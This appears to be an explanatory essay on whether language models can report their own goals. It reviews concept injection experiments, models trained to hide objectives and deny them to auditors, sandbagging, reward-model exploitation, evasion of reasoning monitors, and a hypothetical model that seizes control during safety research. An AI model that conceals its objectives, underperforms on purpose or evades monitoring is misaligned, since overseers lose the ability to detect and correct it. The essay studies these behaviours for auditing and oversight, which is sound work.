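The company should care whether the model guessed its goal or drew on its internal states, because a guess is likely to be wrong when training has produced an odd goal, such as a preference for flights that leave on the hour. A report based on the internal states behind the model's recommendations could be right about odd goals as well as ordinary ones.

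Researchers have tried to determine whether a model's self-reports draw on its internal states in two main ways. Some test whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model can predict it with the same information. Others change something inside the model and see whether it reports the change.

### Predicting oneself better than another model can

The first test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if the model reports the fact correctly and a second model with access to the first one's training data does not. The second model has the same role as the people who watched others choose homes.

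The facts were about what the model would do in hypothetical situations. The travel company could ask its model, "If a customer wanted a city for a weekend break, would the one you named begin with a vowel?" It could then check the answer by asking the model to name a city in a new conversation. Next, it would train a second model on a long record of the first model's answers and ask it to predict what the first model would do in the same situation. If the first model is right more often, it has information about itself that the second model could not learn from the record.

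Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and each model predicted itself better than a different model trained on the same behaviour did. But the models did poorly when the prediction depended on a long output, such as a story, and the training did not carry over well to related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

A model could pass this test by simulating itself, working out which city it would name and then looking at the first letter. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that an outsider can't do this from the prompt alone. They still don't count it as introspection in the strong sense, because the model can make the choice without representing anything about how it made it. Through self-simulation, the model could tell the travel company which of two flights it would recommend. To report its goal, however,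 it would have to simulate many choices and find the pattern in them, which the company can do itself by running the model.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 openly available models, partly on grammar. A model gives every sentence a probability, so researchers can measure what it knows about grammar without asking it. A model that has learned English should give "The keys are on the table" a higher probability than "The keys is on the table". If a model draws on this knowledge when asked which sentence is correct, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

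However, two models trained on much the same text will have similar probabilities. A model's answers may match its own probabilities best simply because every other model differs from it. According to Atkinson and colleagues, similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage in this study.

The two results are compatible because Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict themselves, and models may be able to learn this skill without normally having it. Good models also mostly agree on grammar, so a model's self-report could reveal little that is specific to it. A model with an unusual goal would have more to report, so the failure on grammar is weaker evidence about goals.

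Sometimes a very simple classifier can match a model's accuracy in reporting its own internal activity. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false claims, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and measured how strongly the models' internal activity favoured the false answer. They sorted the measurements into three groups and asked the models which group new cases belonged to. Llama 3 70B was right 54 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 55 per cent of the time. The model could therefore have answered from the names, without any access to its own activity.

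### Concept injection

The second kind of test gives the model an internal state that no observer could infer from the text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in October 2025. It works like this:

1. Choose a concept, such as writing in capital letters. Record the model's internal activity while it reads a prompt in capitals and while it reads an ordinary prompt. The difference between the two is a vector that represents the concept.
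2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on some trials.
3. On those trials, add the vector to the activity at one layer of the network:

   new activity = ordinary activity + strength × concept vector.

4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. Ask the same question on trials without an injection, to see how often the model raises a false alarm.

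When Lindsey injected the vector for capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its answer, before the injection had affected any words it could have read back.

Lindsey set four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness. The table applies them to the travel model.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the travel model could fail |
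|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | It says that it pays no attention to the airline. |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state did. | It has learned the sentence "I favour Northair" and would repeat it even if the preference disappeared. |
| Internality | The description does not come from reading its own earlier output. | It notices that it has recommended Northair 19 times in this conversation. |
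| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before putting it into words. | It begins "I am thinking about", and "Northair" comes out next because that word is the most active. |

Lindsey did not show directly that any model met the fourth criterion, but he looked for indirect evidence by asking the model whether it noticed an unexpected thought. Injecting "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes" more likely.

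In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Lindsey reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named a concept he had injected about 20 per cent of the time, at the best layer and strength. They almost never reported one when none had been injected. He stresses that even these models usually failed. They were the most capable of the nine released models he tested, and the others did worse. Willingness to take part also mattered, since some older models were reluctant, and versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests did better.

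Another of his experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. He made the model give an out-of-place answer, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. By default, the model called the word an accident. When he also injected "bread" into its internal activity from before the answer, it accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the model must have used something else. The first result counts against the prediction that models will defend a replaced answer as their own, although an irrelevant word is easier to notice than a different face. The second shows that changing the model's internal activity can still make it claim an intention it never had.

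### How models detect an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar and colleagues, examines how models detect injections, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, a model whose parameters are public. Tested on 500 concepts with well-chosen settings, the model detected about 39 per cent of injections and raised no false alarms. The researchers found internal "gate" features that push the model towards answering "No" by default, and "evidence carriers" that respond to an injection by reducing the gates' activity. When they reset the 200 strongest gates to their levels without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

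The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that some concept vectors push the model towards "yes". If detection depended on a push along a single line, injecting in one direction might cause a "yes", but injecting in the opposite direction could not. They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions. The model detected the injection in both directions for 23 per cent of pairs, so a push towards "yes" may contribute to detection but can't fully explain it.

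The ability seems to come from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, first showed the ability when developers trained it on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Fine-tuning on good answers alone did not produce the ability.

Later training can also suppress these reports, so a model that says it notices nothing may only have learned to answer that way. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that produces refusals in Gemma, its detection of weaker injections rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts and then deny noticing injected ones too. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a Qwen model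 with 32 billion parameters, which denied injections by default although its internal activity showed clear signs of them. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Yes-or-no questions have a further weakness, because an injection can make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this by asking where the injection was. They gave the model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them, and asked for its label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the result could not depend on the model's earlier output. Three small models from different families gave the right label in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10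 per cent for guessing among the positions. Random vectors of the same size did not produce this result, so the models were responding to more than the size of the disturbance.

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. A group of 32 heads influenced whether a model reported an injection, and one or two others helped select the position it reported. When the researchers redirected those one or two heads to a different token, the models most often answered with that token's position.

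These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common in some versions of the task. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of trials without an injection.

### Detection without knowledge of the content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something has happened to them without being able to identify what. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 54 per cent of injections and Llama 32 per cent. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer.

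The models' wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, and three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". A model with a vague sense of the concept might instead mistake "oceans" for "rivers". When the researchers stopped injecting before the model began to answer, it detected injections almost as often but mentioned the right concept much less. It probably detected a disturbance first and identified the concept later, as the continuing injection pushed its words towards it.

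Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that, with the best prompt, their model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes about 3.2 bits, so the answers contained roughly a third of the information needed. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this method does not clearly separate recognising a concept from merely becoming more likely to say it.

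They also found that injected models are suggestible. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even with settings that avoided this problem, it claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, which suggests that some of the detection was real. Neither model raised a false alarm in trials without an injection, but the researchers ran only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10 and 6 per cent.

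Singh and colleagues question whether models detect injections specifically or just detect that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which text before the question told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When asked whether it had received an injected thought, Gemma 3 27B answered yes in 11 per cent of trials with a real injection and 48 per cent of trials with the text about an obsession. It never answered yes in ordinary trials.

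The researchers then offered three possible answers. The table shows the percentage of times Llama 3.1 70B gave each one for one wording of the question.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing happened" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Injected a concept | 22 | 40 | 38 |
| Added the obsessive text | 55 | 17 | 28 |

After a real injection, the model was almost as likely to say the prompt was responsible. Correct yes-or-no answers therefore don't show that a model recognises an intervention in its internal activity. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal disturbance can still count as introspection, provided the report meets Lindsey's criteria.

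An overseer does not need to settle the part of this dispute about causes. Telling a model that it is obsessed with apples also changes its internal activity, so a model that then reports an injected thought is wrong about the cause but may have noticed a real change. The travel company cares more that its model favours Northair than whether the preference came from training or from the prompt. The findings on content are therefore more worrying, because a report that "something is unusual" is of little use to the company.

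Another question is how hard the information was to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, nine numbered sentences and disturbed its activity during one of them. They then tested whether the model, and a simple classifier trained on its internal activity, could identify that sentence. Early in pretraining, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the model 11.1 per cent, which is chance. By the end of pretraining, the classifier was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent. Even before the model had any training, when its parameters were random, the classifier was right 37 per cent of the time.

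The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model can report it without being able to inspect itself more generally. The early results also show that a network can contain information long before the model can report it. The model's success also depended heavily on the set-up, falling from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent when Rubin and colleagues made the disturbance six layers later.

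### From injected words to goals

In most of these experiments, researchers add a word or a disturbance for a single answer. A goal is a disposition that shows up across many situations, which makes it harder to report in at least two ways.

First, the goal may not be active when someone asks about it. The travel model's preference for Northair is in its parameters and affects its activity when it compares flights. If a customer asks "What are you trying to achieve?" before mentioning any flights, that activity may contain no trace of the preference. The model would have to imagine choosing between flights, or rely on a description of itself that it had learned separately.

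Second, an injection differs from the model's normal activity, whereas a trained goal is part of it, so a mechanism that detects anomalies would not respond to the goal. Such a mechanism might help a model notice that someone had tampered with it during a conversation, but it would not help a model notice that it has favoured Northair since training.

Some trained preferences may be easier to report than this suggests. The constant vector that Wang and colleagues found in their risk-taking model works much like a continuous injection. But if the vector only makes the word "risk" more likely, the model's report would fail Lindsey's fourth criterion.

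Atkinson and colleagues tested something close to goals by comparing models that could report their trained preferences with models that could not. They also ranked the newly trained parts of each network by their importance to one task, either choosing or reporting, then switched on only the highest-ranked parts and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of that behaviour.

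The most important layer for reporting was the 38th in both groups of models. For choosing, it was also the 38th in the accurate models but the 49th in the inaccurate ones, which may be too late for the preference to affect the report. These results are hard to explain if the accurate models, as a group, were only repeating a separately stored description. Researchers can also run the test without understanding what a report means. But the preferences tested were those of fictional characters, not the models' own.

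Developers may be able to train models to read more of their own states. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that models do not observe their internal states during ordinary training, so they have no chance to learn to describe them. Some models send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which of 256 experts a given layer had ranked highest for a particular word. The models learned to do this without losing other abilities. This supports the first half of Perez and Long's proposal, which is to train models on questions about themselves that researchers can check. It doesn't show that the skill would extend to goals, which last much longer than the processing of one word.

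A more direct experiment would combine implanted goals with Binder and colleagues' comparison, which neither Atkinson and colleagues nor Plunkett and colleagues made. The travel company could train a second model on thousands of the first model's recommendations, then ask both how strongly the first model favors Northair. The best goal to test would be one that the recommendations don't reveal, such as a preference for Northair only on routes that no customer has asked about yet. The second model could then only guess, so a correct report from the first would be good evidence that it had drawn on its internal states.

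## Objectives that a model hides, and training it to disclose them

A model that can report its objective may still deny it. Suppose the travel company's model has learned both to prefer Northair and to say so when asked. In a second round of training, the company asks the model about airlines in many ways, rewrites the answers that admit the preference as denials, and fine-tunes the model on the denials. This changes what the model says about airlines but does not train it to recommend different flights, so it keeps choosing Northair while telling customers that it has no favourite.

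Whether the denial is sincere depends on what the model believes about its goal. This model admitted the preference before the second round, so it had some information about the preference, and the training probably taught it to withhold that information. If the model had never admitted anything, its denial could just as well be an honest mistake.

### Models that researchers trained to deny

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, if a reward model gave high scores to long lists, a model trained this way would write long lists whether or not they helped the user. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams that investigated Marks and colleagues'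 model found its objective.

Asking the model reveals much less. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 100 general questions to a replica that other researchers had built from Llama 3.3 70B. They checked whether its answers disclosed 52 habits that served the hidden objective, and the answers disclosed two of them.

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models to practise on, also from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some resemble goals, such as making users emotionally attached or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Others are closer to habits, such as flattering the user. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described researchers discovering the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. A prompt then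 identifies every model as PRISM-4, without mentioning the behaviour.

The researchers next trained the models not to confess. An automated questioner drew admissions from another model that was playing PRISM-4, and a different model rewrote those answers to remove anything revealing. The researchers trained half of the 56 models on the rewritten answers alone. For the other half, they added the original admissions as examples of what to avoid, which made those models confess even less.

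All the models trained on documents had frequently admitted their behaviour before this step, so their later denials look like concealment. Most of the models trained on conversations had not reliably admitted theirs even then. Some did when the researchers wrote the first words of the answer for them, but it is hard to tell whether the others were hiding the behaviour or could never describe it.

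To see what an auditor could still find out, Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 chat with each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. Since the models rarely confessed, most of the correct guesses came from observing their behaviour. Haiku reliably found behaviours that show up in any conversation, such as flattery, but it succeeded in only 1 of 16 attempts with one version of the model that opposes AI regulation.

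The most effective extra tool had the models continue pieces of raw text instead of answering as an assistant, which raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. A similar tool had them write the user's messages. It exposed two models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because the users they invented claimed to work at Anthropic. Their training had evidently taught them to hide this behaviour only when they spoke as an assistant. For the models that had learned from conversations and had also trained against real admissions, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

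One tool lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3 per cent. It pushed a model's internal activity in the direction that separates honest answers from deceptive ones. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on those faults.

### Training a model to admit factual errors

If training can teach a model to deny its objective, it may also be able to teach candour. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried this with training examples that didn't mention objectives. They used each of 385 school-level questions twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. Each time, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant answered honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples and called the method self-report fine-tuning.

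They then gave the model long tasks with a secret instruction and told it to keep the instruction confidential. One task closely resembles the Northair case. The model had to book flights for visitors to a conference, and the secret instruction was to use only American Airlines, although its flights were far more expensive. In another task, the model planned a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Other runs had no secret instruction, so the researchers could also count false admissions. They summarised the results with a standard score,

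F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where recall is the share of secret objectives that the model admits, and precision is the share of its admissions that are true.

The original GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden objective every time, for a score of 0. After the fine-tuning, it scored 0.98 and falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1 per cent of the runs without a secret instruction. It disclosed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details of its objective, depending on the task, compared with none before. In three of the four tasks, it disclosed just as much when the researchers supplied an innocent cover story. It was still as good at carrying out the secret instructions and evading a monitor.

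These results are weak evidence about goals that a model has learned. The secret objective was in the prompt, where the model could still read it, so the experiment tested whether the model would disclose an instruction. The model disclosed the instruction whether or not it had carried it out. A model that had learned to favour Northair in training would have no instruction to repeat. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a secrecy instruction in the prompt is a weaker obstacle than training against disclosure, which the AuditBench models received.

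Training a model to admit factual errors also does not reliably lead it to disclose secret objectives. In one variant, the fine-tuning included a prompt telling the model to admit its factual errors. The model then disclosed nothing in two of the four tasks, perhaps because it had learned only to follow the prompt. When the prompt described an assistant of uncompromising honesty, disclosure improved in two tasks. The training may also make models less accurate, because half of the examples contain a wrong answer. The conference abstract of *Spilling the Beans* describes the method as training models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them. Li and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on three difficult tests of knowledge and mathematics, though two variants did worse on the mathematics.

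### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty during reinforcement learning. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, and judges whether the answer followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

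In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts were wrong. It then confessed that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. Because that is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, it does not measure how often the model confesses after breaking an instruction. The figure would be the same if the model misbehaved in 44 per cent of cases and confessed to nine-tenths of its violations, or if it misbehaved in 8.8 per cent and confessed to half.

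OpenAI also trained a model using an easily fooled grader to score both its answers and its confessions. The answers got worse even as their scores rose. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly every case where it had not complied. OpenAI suggests that a true account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a false one that would convince a judge. This is plausible for word counts, which anyone can check against the letter, but less convincing for the travel model, since "I chose this flight for its convenience" is easy to write and hard to refute.

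According to OpenAI, when the model failed to confess, it was almost always because it was genuinely confused, for example because it had not noticed its mistake. Rewarding honesty cannot fix that confusion or make a system disclose an objective it does not know it has. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept because the training was small-scale.

### Adapters that produce a description

Shenoy and colleagues changed the model being audited instead of relying on its willingness to talk. They built on the adapter that Goel and colleagues had trained to describe the effects of fine-tuning, but used larger models and a wider range of behaviours:

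1. Fine-tune hundreds of copies of one model, each with a different known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home.
2. Write a first-person description of each behaviour.
3. Train a single adapter so that any copy with the adapter attached gives its own description when someone asks a general question, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics.
4. Train the adapter further on pairs of descriptions, so that it favours accurate ones over invented ones.
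5. Attach the adapter to a new model whose behaviour the auditor does not know.

The AuditBench models were not among the copies, and 50 of the 56 gave at least some correct descriptions with the adapter attached. This measure is generous because a model counts even if most of its descriptions are wrong. An investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool Shenoy and colleagues considered. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

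With the adapter, the replica of Marks's model also disclosed 16 of its habits, about a third of the total, up from 2 without it. It never disclosed the objective that explained them, which was to score well with reward models. This may be partly because each copy in the adapter's training had only one main behaviour to describe.

Behaviours are harder to draw out if the model already had them before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench models that never confessed unaided. When they trained the adapter on the ordinary Llama model and then attached it to these two, 22 and 26 per cent of the answers were correct. When they trained it on the AuditBench models themselves, the figures fell to 8 and 10 per cent. A developer who fears that something went wrong in a model's main training would have to train the adapter on the affected model, because no earlier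 version without the problem is available.

The adapter's most serious failure is reporting behaviours that are not there. It tends to describe behaviours from its training set even when attached to models that have none of them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, measured this on eight versions of Qwen3 14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. Overall, 59 per cent of the answers described a distinctive behaviour that was not the right one. The adapter did perfectly with a model that inserted French phrases into its English. It was never right about a model that switched entirely to French after a trigger, and nearly all its answers about that model confidently described something else.

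In July 2026 Kutsyk and Zieliński proposed training a separate adapter for each model. They record the model's internal activity on prompts from its own fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts. The difference between the two averages is a vector that should represent what the model learned. They then train the adapter to keep this vector active while the model answers general questions about itself. An extra constraint makes the model describe the learned behaviour instead of performing it. Without this constraint, a model fine-tuned to answer in French might answer the questions in French without mentioning that it does so.

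They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers was right. The new adapters succeeded on 66 per cent of questions, compared with 39 per cent for the general adapter, and the share of invented behaviours fell from 59 to 29 per cent. The reports were still unreliable about when a behaviour occurs. For example, the travel model might correctly say that it favours one airline, but wrongly add that it does so only for customers who greet it in Spanish. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an auditor could read directly instead.

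Its main promise is therefore to reveal what is not obvious from the data. One model trained on false answers to trivia questions also gave false answers to other kinds of question. An automated judge decided that 420 of the model's 500 reports described this general tendency. But independent raters agreed with only about 30 per cent of a sample of such verdicts covering several models.

### Whether the report is the model's own

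An adapter could remove whatever stops a model from reporting information it already has. It could also act as a decoder, trained on labelled examples to translate traces inside a network into English. In the second case, the adapted model's report would come from a measurement of its internal state, as when the sleeping man learns of his fever from a thermometer.

Shenoy and colleagues favour the first explanation. A minimal adapter attached to a single layer of Qwen3 14B worked 69 per cent as well as the full one, though it had little capacity to learn a complicated code. They also examined a model that added safety warnings to everything it wrote. Even without an adapter, words related to this habit were active in its middle layers when it answered questions about itself, but they faded before the last layers. This shows that the information was present and easy to reach, but not that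 the model could use it, since a decoder would also need the information to be there.

Some of the adapter's errors look more like those of a decoder than those of a model reporting on itself. It guesses behaviours from its training set, and its accuracy depends on what that set contains. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with harmless behaviours in the set, average accuracy on AuditBench's harmful behaviours fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. A model's reports about itself should depend less on what other models had learned, although practice at describing harmless behaviours might also suppress knowledge of harmful ones.

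Kutsyk and Zieliński tested their method at five points during the training of the model that switches to French. The adapters succeeded on at most 8 per cent of questions before the model had properly learned to switch, and on more than half afterwards. If the adapters had only been repeating the fine-tuning data, they should have done equally well from the start. However, a decoder would produce the same pattern, because it would have little to decode until the model had learned the behaviour.

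A fairer test would train an outside program on the same labelled examples, give it full access to the models' internals, and check whether it describes new models as well as the adapter does. The best existing tool that works on a model's internals reached 44 per cent in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, but it was not trained on those examples. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection as Binder and colleagues defined it.

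Li and colleagues came closer to such a test for their own method. They gave the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 records of tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, and questioned it as if it had done them itself. The fine-tuned model detected secret objectives nearly as well as before, though it recovered fewer details and the cover stories now misled it. A model that simply read the record and reported honestly on it could therefore have achieved much of the earlier success.

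The travel company can use a decoder's output if it is accurate, but should not treat it as a self-report. When the decoder is wrong, that doesn't mean the model lied or was confused, so the remedy is better labelled examples. An accurate output also gives the company no reason to trust what the model says without the adapter. A decoder may fail on a goal unlike any of its examples, whereas a model with access to its own goal could report it even if it were unusual.

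### How far an answer should move an overseer

The value of an answer depends on how differently models with and without a hidden objective would respond. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and 5 per cent of the other 900 falsely admit to one. That gives 45 false admissions.

| | If 80% of models with a hidden objective admit it | If 10% admit it |
|---|---|---|
| True admissions | 80 | 10 |
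| False admissions | 45 | 45 |
| Chance of a hidden objective after an admission | 80 / 125 = 64% | 10 / 55 = 18% |
| False denials | 20 | 90 |
| True denials | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of a hidden objective after a denial | 20 / 875 = 2.3% | 90 / 945 = 9.5% |

If models with hidden objectives usually confess when asked, a denial lowers the probability that a model has one from 10 per cent to about 2, but if they rarely confess, it hardly changes the probability. The denial sounds the same in both cases, so an overseer needs evidence about how often such models confess to know how much weight to give it. Experiments in which researchers deliberately train a hidden objective into a model provide some of this evidence, but a model that acquired its objective by accident may be more or less candid.

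False admissions matter just as much. Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on two models that deliberately underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging. It claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of its answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single claim of this kind would raise the probability to

0.1 × 0.33 / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.158) = 19 per cent.

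That would justify a closer look, but the true figure could be quite different, because it rests on only two sandbagging models.

Asking many copies of a model whether it has a hidden objective may add little evidence, because the copies have the same parameters and training. If 80 per cent of models with a hidden objective admit it, and ten denials counted as independent evidence, they would reduce the probability of a hidden objective from 10 per cent to about 1 in 50 million. But the 80 per cent may mean that four-fifths of such models always confess and the rest never do. If models without a hidden objective are equally consistent, the first denial reduces the probability to 2.3 per cent and the next nine don't change it. Repeating a question still helps average out the randomness in a model's answers, but new evidence about its goal has to come from a source that can fail in a different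 way, such as its choices or its internal activity.

Rewarding reassuring answers makes them uninformative. If raters prefer "I have no hidden aims" to an admission, they unintentionally repeat the last stage of AuditBench's training. Once every model has learned to deny having hidden aims, a denial leaves the probability that a model has them at 10 per cent. An overseer who still relies on the old confession rate will put it at 2.3 per cent, so she is worse off than if she had not asked.

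The same can happen when a company tries to repair a model. If it retrains the travel model until the admissions stop, it may have removed the preference for Northair or only the habit of mentioning it. When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained the versions of GPT-4.1 that had learned from wrong quiz answers, the two smaller ones rated themselves much less harmful, although their behaviour had improved only a little. OpenAI's separate reward for confessions is a sensible protection during training. It would be weaker if the company compared several versions of a model and released the one that confessed least, because that also favours versions that misbehave without confessing.

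### Written reasoning as an unprompted report

Models that reason in writing before they answer may reveal an objective without being asked. The travel model might write "Northair costs more, but I should recommend it" while comparing flights. This reasoning can be better evidence than an answer to a question, because the model writes it to do the task and has less reason to make itself look good. But the reasoning is still output, and a model can leave its objective out of it.

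This evidence has recently weakened for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the model's safety documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models.

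OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and in its other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The findings therefore do not show that Astra has an objective to hide. But they make it less reassuring when a model's reasoning shows no misconduct, just as a denial is less reassuring when few models confess. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods besides reading a model's reasoning. Confessions may be one such method, since in OpenAI's early tests they still worked when the model had answered without writing any reasoning.

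## Objectives that a model cannot foresee

Suppose the travel company's model recommends flights fairly and honestly reports that it has no favourite airline. The company then lets it negotiate yearly contracts with airlines for the first time, and it gives nearly all the business to Northair. The model's earlier report was still honest, but it may have had no way to predict how it would award contracts.

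### Unknowing misalignment

The essay *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* calls an AI system misaligned if it pursues goals fairly coherently across situations and behaves egregiously in some of them. For example, a model might work as a helpful assistant until people hand AI safety research over to it, and then try to take control. The system is *unknowingly* misaligned if it is less confident than its human overseers that it will behave this way, and less sure of the goals behind the behaviour. The overseers might have discovered the problem by testing the model in staged situations, while the model expects to stay helpful.

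The definition compares the system with its overseers, so a bad goal that nobody suspects does not meet it. For example, neither the travel company nor its model predicted the contracts.

The essay describes several ways a system could fail to foresee its own behaviour. Developers might filter stories about AI takeovers out of the training text, so that the idea never occurs to the system until it meets an obvious opportunity. A system might have a secret loyalty that a password activates, and not know about it until it reads the password. Its goals might also change after it reflects at length on its values, or after it learns how people have treated AI systems.

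In some of these cases the system's answer is already false, and in others it is true now but will become false. A system with a password-activated loyalty is already disposed to serve someone else, so its belief about its goal is false. A system that will change its mind after a great deal of philosophy may be describing its present goal correctly. To warn its overseers, it would have to predict what it would want after reflecting, much as a person might try to predict what they will value in ten years.

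### Why a lie detector would not flag such a system

A lie detector tests for insincerity, and an unknowingly misaligned system is sincere but mistaken. The detector should therefore give the same result for that system as for a harmless one. The essay adds that a system cannot confess to behaviour it doesn't expect, and that overseers who read its reasoning may find no sign of that behaviour because the system has never thought about it.

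Misaligned systems that do not know they are misaligned can be rare and still make up a large share of those that pass a lie detector. Suppose that of 1,000 misaligned systems, 955 know about their misalignment and deny it, and 45 do not know. A detector that catches 95 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest answers would miss about 48 of the liars and 43 of the systems that do not know. That second group would be less than 5 per cent of the total but nearly half of those that pass.

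A system can be harmful even if it doesn't know its long-term goals. The essay compares such a system to a person who suspects she will want children one day and freezes her eggs before she is sure. A system that suspects it has some long-term goal could likewise have a reason to gain influence early.

### The 4.5 per cent estimate

The essay estimates how often misaligned systems will be in this position by multiplying three guesses.

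| Condition | Guess | One reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot learn its values from its internal states. | 25% | Developers may not train models to introspect, or may train them not to. |
| It cannot work out its values from its past behaviour or by imagining future situations. | 30% | Models' conceptual and moral reasoning seems to lag behind their coding. |
| People can discover its values through experiments, and the system cannot. | 60% | People can restrict which experiments it runs and which results it sees. |

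The product is 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.045, or 4.5 per cent.

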